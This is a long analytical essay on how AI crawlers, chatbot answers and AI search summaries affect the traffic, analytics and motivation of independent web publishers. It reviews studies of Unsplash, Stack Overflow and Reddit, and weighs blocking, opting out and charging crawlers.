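Headers and tags can't identify a reader who learns of a site from a chatbot and later types its address. If ChatGPT tells Anders that Ruth's site is the best source on valve radios and he visits it the next day, her statistics record a direct visit. PPC Land describes research at Rutgers and Wharton on publishers that blocked AI crawlers and then lost traffic. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to less exposure in AI answers, not to missing referral clicks. If they are right, being named in an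 answer helps a publisher more than the ratio suggests.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the load. Mistral had the worst ratio in October, but its fetcher made only 0.37% of AI bots' requests. Googlebot had one of the best ratios and made nearly a quarter of all crawler requests. A high ratio doesn't have to mean a high cost, either. At 50 kilobytes a page, the 4,049 pages that Perplexity fetched per visitor total about 200 megabytes, which would cost 1.4 cents at the rate Read the Docs paid. An owner may reasonably find the exchange unfair at any price, but the bill depends on what the server has to do for each request.

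### Whether anyone is reading

Writers on free or fixed-price hosting may never pay extra for crawler traffic, but bots can still ruin their visitor statistics. disassociated's *AI scraper bots like your website content, you should feel grateful* (2025) describes checking these statistics every morning and losing hope that a post has gone viral when the visitors turn out to be scrapers. Legaltech Monitor (2026) argues that using website statistics to show a law library's value was always questionable and is now "downright pointless".

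The simplest visitor counters use the server's log, which records every request. Others, including Google Analytics, put a small script on the page and count only visitors whose browsers run it. In one week PatronView's server sent out 1.28 million full pages, while its script recorded 5,977 page views. The script gave a better idea of the human audience, because most bots do not run it.

Some bots do run the analytics script, though. In November 2025, PatronView's statistics showed about 4,000 "visitors" over a few days, nearly all of whom opened one page and left. The site gets so many bots that even a tiny proportion running the script can distort the count. If only 0.2% of the automated page loads in that later week had triggered it, they would have accounted for about 2,500 of the 5,977 page views.

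How well filtering corrects the count depends on how many people read the page. Suppose Ruth's filter removes 95% of bot views and 5% of human views. Her popular post on hum gets 600 human views and 1,400 bot views a month, of which the filter leaves 570 and 70. The total of 640 is close to the 600 human views she actually had. If AI summaries then reduce her human views to 450, the counter falls to about 500, so she can see that she is losing readers.

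An obscure post might get 20 human views and the same 1,400 bot views. The filter leaves 19 of the human views and 70 of the bot views, so the counter shows 89, about four fifths of them from bots. If bot traffic doubles the next month, the count rises to 159, and Ruth may think she has found a new audience. Filtering is therefore least reliable for beginners and writers on obscure subjects, who have the most reason to wonder whether anyone is reading.

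Comments used to be another way to tell whether people were reading. A bot that posted the same advertisement everywhere was easy to spot, but a language model can read Ruth's post and write a plausible compliment about her choice of capacitors. Spam filters help, but a strict one may discard Anders's correction of a component value, and a lenient one leaves Ruth to sort the queue herself. Ignoring the queue can be risky. LearnCpp's *This is why we can’t have nice things* describes how bots posted illegal material in the forum of a programming tutorial site. The web host suspended the account, and the whole site was down for five days.

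Bots also fill in newsletter sign-up forms, so not every entry on an email list is somebody who asked to join. A newsletter service that charges by the number of subscribers will charge for the fake ones. Asking each new subscriber to click a link in a confirmation email removes most fake sign-ups, but also loses some real people who never see the message.

Confirmation does not show who reads the newsletter. Services usually detect an opened email by including a tiny image and recording when something downloads it. Some mail programs and security filters download images automatically, so an email can count as opened when nobody has looked at it. Clicks are unreliable too, because security filters may follow links to check them. Ruth can learn more from subscribers who write back about their radios, but most people who enjoy a newsletter never reply.

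## Discouragement: whether people publish less

Premise 4 of the case for decline is that writers publish less when they lose readers or see machines use their work. It is the least measured step in the argument. Researchers have tracked contributors to photo libraries, forums and question-and-answer sites, but hardly anyone has followed a sample of personal sites to see whether their owners keep writing. Those findings apply only partly to someone like Ruth, and the rest of the evidence comes from writers' own accounts.

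### The choice to publish

Suppose that a person publishes if

*a* + *vR* − *c* − *u* > 0.

Here *a* is what the writing is worth to its author even if nobody reads it, *R* is the number of human readers, and *v* is what each reader is worth to the author in money, conversation or credit. *c* is the money and time the writing takes, and *u* is how much the author dislikes having machines use the work. Diversion and crowding out lower *R*. Crawlers can raise *c* by causing outages, and they distort the statistics the author uses to estimate *R*.

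A hypothetical recipe writer publishes only for income, so *a* and *u* are zero. Her site gets 100,000 visits a month, earns $20 per thousand visits and costs $1,200 a month to run, which leaves a surplus of $800. Search engines supply 70,000 of those visits, half of them from queries that now show an AI summary. If summaries cut these 35,000 visits by 40%, close to the fall that Agarwal and Sen measured, she loses 14,000 visits. The remaining 86,000 bring in $1,720, and her surplus drops to $520. She loses 14% of her visits but 35% of her surplus, because her costs stay the same.

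She breaks even at 60,000 visits. Even if every search that leads to her site showed a summary, the same 40% fall would leave her with 72,000 visits and a surplus of $240. But if her search visits fell by 60%, as Chartbeat found for small publishers from all causes together, she would have 58,000 visits and lose $40 a month. She may well stop before she loses money, since $520 is poor pay for a month's work if she could earn more elsewhere.

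A diarist, by contrast, may write for his own sake. Say the writing itself is worth $60 a month to him, his hosting and time cost $25, and his dislike of AI training amounts to $15. He comes out $20 ahead even with no readers, so losing readers can't discourage him. He would stop only if his costs and his dislike of AI training together exceeded $60.

Most people are somewhere between these two, and the terms are less separate than they appear in the formula. Much of the pleasure of writing may come from imagining a reader, in which case *a* falls along with *R*. People can also publish less often instead of stopping.

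### Photographs released for AI training

The best attempt to measure *u* comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset describing 25,000 nature photographs, which companies could use to train AI. The photographers were not paid and could not opt out, although they could delete their pictures or accounts.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in Unsplash's dataset with 3,754 who had suitable photographs but none in it. Unsplash had taken the first 25,000 matches its database returned, in no deliberate order, so luck played a large part in the selection.

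The affected contributors had been uploading 2.9 photographs a month. After the release they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group's trend would predict, a fall of 38%. About 4.5% of their accounts were gone by May 2023, compared with 3.8% in the comparison group. The fall in uploads was larger among photographers who advertised themselves for hire, and it grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when AI image generators became widely available. The researchers also checked Instagram posts for some of the photographers and found that they had not cut back there.

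The 38% is probably too high. People with many photographs were more likely to be in the dataset, and the affected contributors had been uploading about three times as many photographs as the comparison group. Very active people often slow down. If both groups had halved their uploads, from 3 photographs a month to 1.5 and from 1 to 0.5, the affected group would have lost one more photograph a month than the comparison group, even if nobody had reacted to AI.

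Peukert and colleagues also compared proportional changes, which avoids this problem. They found no fall in the full sample, but a fall of about 16% when they left out the most active 5% of contributors, and 18% when they left out the most active 10%. The timing raises another doubt, because the paper describes the drop as immediate but counts from late June, when Unsplash compiled the dataset. Unsplash did not announce the dataset until 6 August.

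A modest reaction among ordinary contributors still seems likely. Contributors whose photographs were in the dataset were three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash's later paid programme, which forbids AI training. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to how people with personal sites would react. An Unsplash contributor can stop uploading and still show new work on Instagram, whereas Ruth's site is her main outlet. Ruth can also ask AI companies not to crawl her site, and she may never learn whether a model was trained on her post.

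### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer each other's questions, is the usual example of a community that AI emptied. Its busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 new questions. In July 2026 it had 1,442, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
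| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

Questions on Stack Overflow began declining years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, falling by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, the site would have received roughly a million questions in 2025, but it received about a tenth of that. Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against blaming AI for the whole fall after 2022, because the site's moderators went on strike in 2023 and its policies on AI content changed. It also had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. Those are good explanations for some of the decline, but chatbots are a much better explanation for the faster falls after the strike ended in August 2023, of 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

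The pattern of losses also suggests that chatbots are a cause. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research that found a 25% fall in activity on the site within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages, which models handle best. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate the difficulty of Python questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to under 7% in three years, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

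If these shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025, and the number of easy questions fell even faster.

Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has no need to post the question on Stack Overflow, so not posting it isn't a sign of discouragement. The volunteers who write the answers are more like Ruth, since they explain things to strangers without pay. In the sample studied in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), 2,802 people answered questions both before and after ChatGPT's release, averaging about 2.8 answers in each period. Another 4,506 answered only before the release, and 611 only after it.

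The number of people answering therefore fell by more than half, while those who stayed kept answering at the same rate. Discouragement may explain some of the departures, but people leave any site over time, and there were also fewer questions to answer. The small number of newcomers is more worrying for the site, because it needs new volunteers to replace those who leave. Blogging as a whole also needs new writers to replace those who stop, although a single personal blog doesn't.

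### Why Reddit did not follow

Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, cite earlier research that found no drop on Reddit's programming forums comparable to Stack Overflow's. They note that the Reddit forums have stronger social ties. A programmer who enjoys talking with the other members has a reason to post even when a chatbot could answer the question.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* covered a wider range of advice. It compared 26 forums for practical questions, such as legal, medical and computer problems, with 90 hobby forums, in the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums. That rise could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The six months end in May 2023, when many people had yet to try a chatbot. By 2024 and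 2025 the advice forums were up by 24%, but by then Google had begun sending more searchers to Reddit.

The study also gives a reason for caution about blaming AI for a decline in blogging. Forums for idle curiosity, where people ask for simple explanations or help identifying an odd object, lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's launch relative to the hobby forums. But the researchers ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, and found that these forums had already been losing about 18% a year. The loss after the launch may therefore have continued an earlier decline, even though chatbots are good at answering such questions.

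Some independent writing, such as Ruth's post on hum, serves much the same purpose as a Stack Overflow answer. A blog whose regular readers argue in the comments is more like Reddit, because it offers company that a chatbot doesn't replace as easily. Both comparisons are loose, since people on Stack Overflow and Reddit usually write in reply to somebody, while a blogger has to start unprompted.

### What one sign of interest is worth

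Wachs and colleagues tested whether a small sign of appreciation makes people contribute more. Between June and October 2022 they gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 people who had posted questions. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received an upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who did not. The upvote had a larger effect on answering other people's questions, which 18.4% of recipients did, compared with 16.3% of the others. This second effect was still present after twelve weeks.

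A single upvote led about one extra person in 48 to help a stranger. Part of the effect on answering came from visibility, since an upvote moves a question up the site's lists and makes a reply more likely. Earlier experiments that Wachs and colleagues review found larger effects from public recognition. Symbolic awards raised the retention of Wikipedia editors by roughly 20%, and tokens of thanks from fellow editors raised their productivity by 60%.

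So *v* can be above zero even without payment. A second upvote added nothing to the first, which suggests that *vR* is not a straight line. The first few signs of interest may matter far more than the next hundred. If that holds for bloggers, a fall from 600 readers to 450 may hardly affect Ruth's enthusiasm, while a beginner who goes from two appreciative readers to none might give up.

The experiments added signs of appreciation that people were not expecting. They did not measure the effect of losing familiar ones, such as readers' thanks, because of AI summaries. That effect could be larger or smaller.

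Wachs and colleagues connect these findings with what Taraborelli called the "paradox of reuse" in 2015. The more useful a site's content becomes to other systems, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it. Suppose one in 10,000 readers of an online encyclopedia becomes an editor. If search engines and chatbots answer enough questions from its articles to cut its readers from 10 million to 8 million, it gains 800 new editors instead of 1,000. With fewer editors, its articles slowly go out of date, and the systems that reuse them get worse too.

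Reuse can also increase contributions, as when Google's summaries cited Reddit and the number of comments there rose. Readers of a personal site don't become co-authors, so the site declines only if its owner loses interest. Its decline may then harm other sites. When the reference site overfishing.org closed, the Wikipedia contributor Amir Aharoni pointed out that Wikipedia relies on such specialised sites for its sources.

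### Writers who stopped

A Dutch volunteer named Pepijn ran overfishing.org for 21 years. The site had about 300 pages on the state of the world's fish stocks and no advertising. Students, teachers and journalists regularly wrote in with questions. In late 2023 Pepijn noticed that the site got about 750 American visitors on some days and only 50 on others. Eventually 50 became normal. Pepijn concluded that Google was testing AI summaries region by region, and closed the site in February 2024. PPC Land's *AI Overviews killed overfishing.org and it's not alone* (2026) quotes Pepijn's explanation: "With that gone I don't just want to feed misinformation machine".

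The diagnosis may be wrong, because Google did not show summaries to all US users until three months after the site closed, and a fall from 750 to 50 is about twice as steep as the experiment found for the first link below a summary. For premise 4, though, Pepijn's reaction matters more than the cause of the fall. Pepijn earned nothing from the site but still gave it up when the readers left, because its whole purpose was to inform the public. The workload and a new child may also have contributed, since the pages needed constant correction to stay accurate and Pepijn had recently become a parent.

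Income matters more in other cases. Bouliane, whose guide to German bureaucracy lost three quarters of its traffic, has stopped writing new guides and is using the time to prepare to earn a living another way. Many other site owners have contacted him privately. Some have put their work behind a paywall, and others keep their sites online but no longer update them. A survey that looked only for closed sites would miss these changes.

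Bloomberg interviewed 25 publishers and people who work with them for an article carried by The Star. Many said they would have to close or find another way to reach readers. PPC Land reports that at least three of the sites represented at Google's October 2024 meeting have since shut down. That is a high proportion of the 20 publishers Google invited, but Google's ranking changes had already hurt the sites that attended.

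Some bloggers keep publishing after declaring their blogs dead. Michael Miszczak calls himself "just a travel blogger with a dead blog" in *The Slopularity Is Upon Us* (2025), a post on that same blog, Just Pack. He now earns a fraction of what he once did. In *How Google and AI are Killing Travel Blogs Like Mine*, Amanda reports that she lost roughly 40% of her traffic and 34% of her advertising income in 2024, and she considers herself lucky. A 34% fall in income would shrink the recipe writer's monthly surplus from $800 to $120. Someone who loves the work might continue for that amount, at least for a while.

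Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish technologist who has published online since 1999, gives the most complete statement of discouragement. Fenollosa (2026), in *Os podéis quedar internet. Enhorabuena por la victoria* ("You can keep the internet. Congratulations on your victory"), writes that every incentive he had to create for the web is gone. He wrote it after reading a similar farewell by another blogger, Rachel Kroll.

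He blames social media first, because he says it taught people to scroll through a feed instead of visiting sites they like. He has more than 30,000 followers on Twitter and expected fewer than 1% of them to see the link to his post. He blames language models second. He uses them every day and considers training on his work legal, but he would rather not work unpaid for companies that leave his name out of their models' answers.

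His third reason is a form of *u* that the Unsplash study could not capture. An encyclopedia written by a language model had published an article about him, assembled from decades of his posts. He found nothing false in it, but was shaken to see his political views in a profile he could not edit or remove. Writing about one's life in scattered posts used to be a tolerable risk because few strangers would read them all. A model can read them in seconds, and this may worry diarists most, even though they have the least to fear from lost traffic.

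Fenollosa does not intend to disappear completely, and he admits the irony of publishing an article about the pointlessness of publishing articles.

### Writers who carry on

For some people, generated text is a reason to publish more. In *A Silver Lining of Slop*, Brennan (2026) describes his annoyance at realising halfway through a blog post that a model had written it. He used to hold back short pieces because he thought they weren't good enough. Now that others publish posts they didn't write, he sees less reason to be so strict and expects to publish more small things. In the model, generated pages have lowered his *c*, because he spends less effort on meeting his own standard.

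Struyf, who has blogged about software since 2010, writes in *Is blogging still a thing?* (2026) that his human traffic is dipping. In one day, ChatGPT's user-triggered fetcher made about 2,220 requests to his site, mostly for his reviews. He is content with that because he wants to share what he knows, and he doesn't much mind whether it reaches people through his site or ChatGPT. He never expected the blog to earn money directly. It supports his conference talks and software projects, and writing helps him think.

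AI has also made blogging easier for Struyf. A program asks him 10 to 50 questions about a topic and then turns his answers into a draft. A detector might well flag the result as generated, but he is still publishing his own opinions and experience. Some of the growth in generated text therefore comes from people who have not been discouraged from publishing.

Not everyone who is angry at AI companies stops publishing. Jatan is furious about what they are doing to the web and said so on an open web page, in *In which AI kills the human Web, or at least its spirit*. John Dalesandro eventually put his site back online.

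These accounts show that all the terms in the formula influence real people, but not how many people each one affects. People who keep publishing can say so on their blogs, while most of those who stop probably don't announce it. On the other hand, a dramatic farewell attracts more links and press coverage than a routine post.

### Nobody has counted the blogs

Comparing the number of active independent sites before and after 2022 would be the obvious test of premise 4, but no reliable census seems to exist. The most widely circulated figure, 600 million blogs, is close to useless for this purpose.

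Master Blogging's *How Many Blogs Are There Worldwide in 2026?* (2026) gives the total of 600 million blogs and attributes 518 million of them to Tumblr, a social platform where every account comes with a blog. The article also puts the number of posts at 7.5 million a day. If both numbers were right, the average blog would publish once every 80 days. Many of the blogs must therefore be inactive. An abandoned blog stays in the total for as long as it is online, so the total could keep rising even if everyone who now writes a blog stopped.

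Spam makes blogs even harder to count. Blog Herald's *Number of blogs now exceeds 50 million worldwide* cites research from the late 2000s which found that about 75% of blogs on Blogspot, Google's free service, were spam. Blog Herald's *How many blogs are there?* (2008) compares the question to asking how many conversations take place in a city on a given day, since the answer depends on what one counts.

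In a more recent article, Blog Herald argues that the number of actively maintained blogs is shrinking for the first time in about ten years. This may be right, but the article gives no count of active blogs. It relies on industry surveys, one analyst's model and reports from veteran bloggers, and the blogger it profiles is a composite of several people. It mostly blames lower search rankings, falling advertising income and the appeal of platforms that pay writers directly.

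An accurate count of people who publish should include those who start as well as those who quit. Suppose 1,000 people were writing about old radios in 2021, and by 2026, 300 of them had stopped and 400 others had started. Someone who followed only the original group would report a 30% decline, although the number of writers had risen to 1,100. Bloggers' testimony has the same bias, because longtime bloggers notice when their friends stop but rarely notice a stranger's first post. Researchers would also need to exclude generated sites, which could hide a fall in the number of human ones.

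### Older reasons to leave a blog

Blogging's growth was slowing long before ChatGPT. Arnold (2009), in *Blogging Statistics and Demographics*, reports that people were creating about 160,000 new blogs a month in early 2006, many of them spam, and that the number then fell to 100,000. Social networks were growing at the time and offered an easier way to share a holiday photograph or an opinion with friends.

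In 2013 Google closed Google Reader, a popular program for following blogs through their RSS feeds. Loyal readers could switch to another program, but some surely never did. Writers who lost these readers came to depend more on search engines and social networks, so the later arrival of AI summaries hurt them more. It is hard to say how many people stopped writing as a result, because nobody was counting active blogs then either.

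Search traffic could also fall for reasons other than AI. Digital Citizen, a technology site run by a team of three or four, had excellent traffic for many years before it began to fall in the second half of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Advertising was never a dependable source of income either. Ennen (2025), in *Does Anyone Still Have a Blog?*, points out that a company may pay a blogger well one year and drop her the next, which is one reason writers have moved to services where readers pay them directly.

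The choice is therefore seldom between a blog and nothing. If *b* is what a person would gain by putting the same effort into a newsletter, a video channel or a paid job, the condition for publishing on a personal site becomes

*a* + *vR* − *c* − *u* > *b*.

A blog can lose its author because *b* has risen, even if nothing on the left-hand side has fallen. If the recipe writer still had her original surplus of $800 a month but could earn $1,000 from a newsletter with the same work, she would have a good reason to leave her site that had nothing to do with AI.

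Some of these causes should produce different patterns. If AI summaries were the main cause, sites that answer factual questions and depend on search would have stopped publishing at a higher rate than sites for personal essays and diaries, and the gap would have widened after 2024. Writers with loyal followings would have left their sites, whatever their subject, if newsletters were the main cause, and most would still be publishing elsewhere.

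Bloggers who move to newsletters are still publishing, but their readers get something different. Ennen notes that many successful newsletter writers are journalists who were already well known, that old blogs were free to read, and that newsletters are less often personal. The lifestyle blog Oh Joy published three times a day at its busiest, and three times a week until shortly before its eighteenth anniversary, when it stopped posting for a couple of months. Its author said that the summer had been hectic and that she was working on new products, a book proposal and her newsletter, where she was posting every week.

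## Blocking, charging, withdrawing and writing for machines

A writer who is unhappy about machine visitors has options besides putting up with them or giving up the site. Ruth could block the crawlers, charge them, move her writing somewhere they can't reach, or decide she wants machines to read it.

### Blocking crawlers

The easiest way to block a crawler is to name it in robots.txt. This takes Ruth a minute, but it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) cites research by Kim and colleagues, which found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter and that some kinds, including AI crawlers, rarely checked the file. The list also needs updating as new crawlers appear. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their files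 between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly left theirs unchanged.

A network such as Cloudflare can enforce the owner's choice by refusing a request before it reaches the server, which also reduces the server's load. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* reports that new Cloudflare sites block all AI crawlers by default, so some owners may be blocking them without having decided to.

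Filters of this kind also catch people. At the error rates found in the Bamberg study, they would hold up 42 to 90 of the 600 human requests for Ruth's post each month. If a third of those visitors gave up, she would lose 14 to 30 page views a month for relief that her plain pages hardly need.

Other sites make each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, uses a hash, a function that turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. The browser appends different numbers to a given text until it finds one that makes the hash begin with enough zeros. If the puzzle requires four zeros in base 16, this takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses. A phone that makes 100,000 guesses a second needs about two thirds of a second. The visitor then gets a pass that lasts for days.

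The puzzle is supposed to be trivial for a reader and burdensome for a crawler, but even a large crawl can solve it for little money. If each of the 361,844 addresses that visited PatronView in one day had needed its own pass, together they would have had to make about 24 billion guesses. A single processor core making two million guesses a second could finish in a little over three hours, for well under a dollar. Puzzles probably work mainly because many scrapers don't run scripts. If so, they will stop fewer scrapers as operators adapt. They also shut out readers who have turned scripts off, and search engines too, unless the owner makes an exception.

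Blocking can reduce crawler load, and it suits writers who dislike having machines use their work. It doesn't reduce crowding out, since generated pages rank as high as before. It does little to prevent diversion, because a chatbot that can't open Ruth's post can usually find similar capacitor values elsewhere. Blocking also doesn't remove text from datasets and models that already contain it.

### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

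Zhao and Berman provide the best evidence on whether blocking AI crawlers reduces a site's human readership. They studied 30 newspaper websites, 24 of which blocked the crawlers through robots.txt, most in the second half of 2023. Because the sites started blocking at different times, the researchers could compare those that had just blocked with those that had not yet done so or never did.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, reported that blocking cut total traffic by 23% and human traffic by 14%. A revision in April 2026 switched from monthly to weekly data, ended the analysis before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and put the loss at about 7% over the first six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar averages but different degrees of certainty. With SimilarWeb's estimates of all visits, the plausible range was a loss of 13% to a loss of less than 1%.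 With Comscore's records of visits by a panel of real people, it was a loss of 14% to a gain of 2%. Because the Comscore range includes zero, the evidence that fewer people visited is weaker than the evidence that total visits fell. After about 20 weeks, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

The researchers checked for several other explanations for the fall. Of the 24 newspapers that blocked, 19 made no other change to robots.txt around that time. When the researchers replaced the real blocking dates with random ones, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall.

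Their explanation, that the newspapers lost exposure in chatbots' answers, is hard to reconcile with the speed of the fall. A new line in robots.txt would not remove information about a newspaper from a model already trained on it, and chatbots sent publishers little traffic before May 2024. The drop may be real, but its cause is unclear.

The result is a poor guide for small sites. Even the least visited of the 30 newspapers averaged about 937,000 visits a day. For news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, the estimate was a 2% gain, but the range, from a 9% loss to a 14% gain, is too wide to show that blocking is harmless. If lost brand exposure explains the result, Ruth would probably be less affected because her brand is not well known. Most of her readers come from Google, and blocking GPTBot in robots.txt does not affect Google's search results. She would give up the chance of a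 chatbot introducing her to new readers, which matters more to a beginner than to a writer with an established audience.

### Refusing AI summaries

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search and AI summaries, so blocking it removes a site from both. Until 2026, an owner who wanted to stay in search but keep a page's text out of the summaries also had to give up the preview text under the ordinary link.

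On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers and from the training of the models that generate them. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it covers Ruth as well as the *Financial Times*. Google must not lower a page's ordinary search ranking or display the page differently because its owner has opted out. It must also take reasonable steps to credit the pages it uses, and tell publishers how often people see and click on their links in AI features. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. The CMA added a provision to stop Google from retaliating in other countries.

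Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages is due in March 2027. The CMA turned down several other requests. Google does not have to offer separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or remove text that its models have already learned from. Google may still obtain withheld pages from open datasets, which presumably include Common Crawl's archive. Many publishers wanted separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block one and admit the other. The CMA agreed that this could work about as well but judged the new controls more proportionate. It did not decide whether Google should pay.

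In June, Google began a UK test of a control that lets sites opt out of its AI search features. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the control became available worldwide on 31 August. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that a site that opts out will receive no visits from AI features, and that those features may still show similar content from other sites. A separate setting, Google-Extended, covers AI training.

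That warning about other sites is the main difficulty for Ruth. Agarwal and Sen's averages for the first link on pages with any summary at the top give a rough idea of what opting out would do for her post.

| Situation | Clicks for Ruth per 100 searches |
|---|---|
| A summary cites her page | 12, plus perhaps 1 from the summary |
| She opts out and the summary uses other pages | 12 |
| No summary appears | 23 |

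If she opts out alone, she loses the one extra click and regains none of the other eleven. She would recover those only if her page had an answer that Google couldn't find elsewhere, or if enough other publishers opted out with her. Some of them may no longer be free to do so. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing.

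Most publishers seem to be waiting. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" until Google supplies data on clicks. The CMA required Google to give UK publishers those figures by 3 December, but Abu-Fadel reported in November that Google had not said whether publishers elsewhere would get them. News sites have another reason to hesitate. An analyst quoted by Search Engine Journal expects those that opt out to disappear from the Top Stories links inside AI Overviews, though Google has not confirmed this.

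Opting out makes more sense for someone who objects to the use itself or fears being misquoted. It would have addressed Pepijn's worry about feeding a "misinformation machine", but it would not have brought back overfishing.org's readers.

### Charging crawlers

Charging for access means blocking crawlers unless their operators pay. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* announced a trial in July 2025. As Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* explains, a crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives status code 402 (Payment Required) and a price. If its operator has agreed to pay, the crawler receives the page with the usual status code 200. Cloudflare handles the payment.

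A site owner can allow, charge or block each crawler, but Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* states that every crawler the owner charges pays the same price. Godberry Studios puts the minimum at one cent per page and reports that owners can make some pages free, but they can't set a higher price for their best work.

Suppose bots send 1,400 requests a month to Ruth's catalogue of circuit diagrams, and 700 of them come from AI companies' crawlers. At a cent per request, the companies would owe her $7 a month. The advertising income she might lose to AI summaries is also small. If a human visit earns her half a cent, the 150 monthly visits that summaries might take from her post on hum are worth 75 cents.

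However, Ruth would earn the $7 only if crawlers fetched as many pages at a cent each as they do for free. A company paying by the page would first cut its repeat visits to pages that haven't changed. If half the 700 requests disappear, and operators pay for only a tenth of the rest, she earns 35 cents. Tumbleson's hobby site is an extreme example. GPTBot made nearly 5 million requests to it in a fortnight, which would have cost OpenAI almost $50,000 at one cent a page. OpenAI would surely not have paid that for pages about one video game.

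The early adopters EMARKETER lists are large publishers, such as Condé Nast, *Time* and the Associated Press. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms over the past year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A publisher with a large archive and lawyers can negotiate such a deal, but an AI company has little reason to negotiate with Ruth individually.

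Cloudflare is moving away from charging by the crawl. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since a crawler might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is working with smaller AI search companies on a new model, Pay Per Use. One of them, Ceramic.ai, would pay a site when its content appears in Ceramic's search results. This could suit Ruth better if people often ask about humming radios, but Conroy calls the model an experiment and doesn't give any site's earnings.

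Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a common standard meant to solve the bargaining problem. Its founders, who include a co-creator of RSS, launched it in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers. A site's owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The terms can allow free use, require credit, or set a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. A nonprofit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for all its members together, much as a music rights society does for songwriters.

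Posting terms doesn't oblige AI companies to accept them, and a site earns nothing unless they do. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by the time version 1.0 appeared in December 2025. But when RSL launched, none of the largest AI companies had publicly agreed to pay. Networks can enforce the terms by refusing crawlers without a licence, but this is a form of blocking and carries the same risks to Ruth's human readers.

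### How payment could cost writers their audience

Even if the money arrived, it might not bring readers. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) argue this with a mathematical model of a platform such as a stock photography site. The platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside the output of an AI trained on that work.

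Buyers have different tastes, which the model represents as positions on a line from 0 to 1, with a creator at each end. If a creator's work has quality *q* and costs *P*, a buyer at distance *d* from that creator gets a benefit of

*q* − *P* − *d*.

The AI can match anybody's taste exactly, so its output has no *d*. The platform charges as much for that output as buyers will pay. Each creator has a fixed cost of staying on the platform. Creators who leave take their training data with them, which makes the AI worse.

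Without compensation, the weaker creator depends entirely on sales, so the platform keeps *P* low enough for that creator to find some buyers. Otherwise it would lose the data. With compensation, a share of the AI revenue covers the weaker creator's costs. The platform can then raise *P* without losing the data, and those buyers move to the AI.

To illustrate the size of the change, suppose the creators' work has qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the AI's output has a quality of 0.7. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales and, with compensation, split half the AI revenue equally. The weaker creator's fixed cost is 0.04. The model's equations then give these results.

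| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 20% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 40% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | 40% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 0.13 |
| Platform's profit | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the second column. Compensation raises the weaker creator's income but leaves them with no customers. Someone who works only for income might welcome this, but a writer who hopes to hear from readers would not.

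The model fits independent websites only loosely. Ruth's posts are free, so no platform sets their price. She also can't withdraw her data, because archives and trained models would keep what they have even if she closed the site. The model's incentives may still apply, though. An AI company that needs new writing has some reason to send readers to writers, as long as having readers is what keeps them writing, and paying writers directly would weaken that reason.

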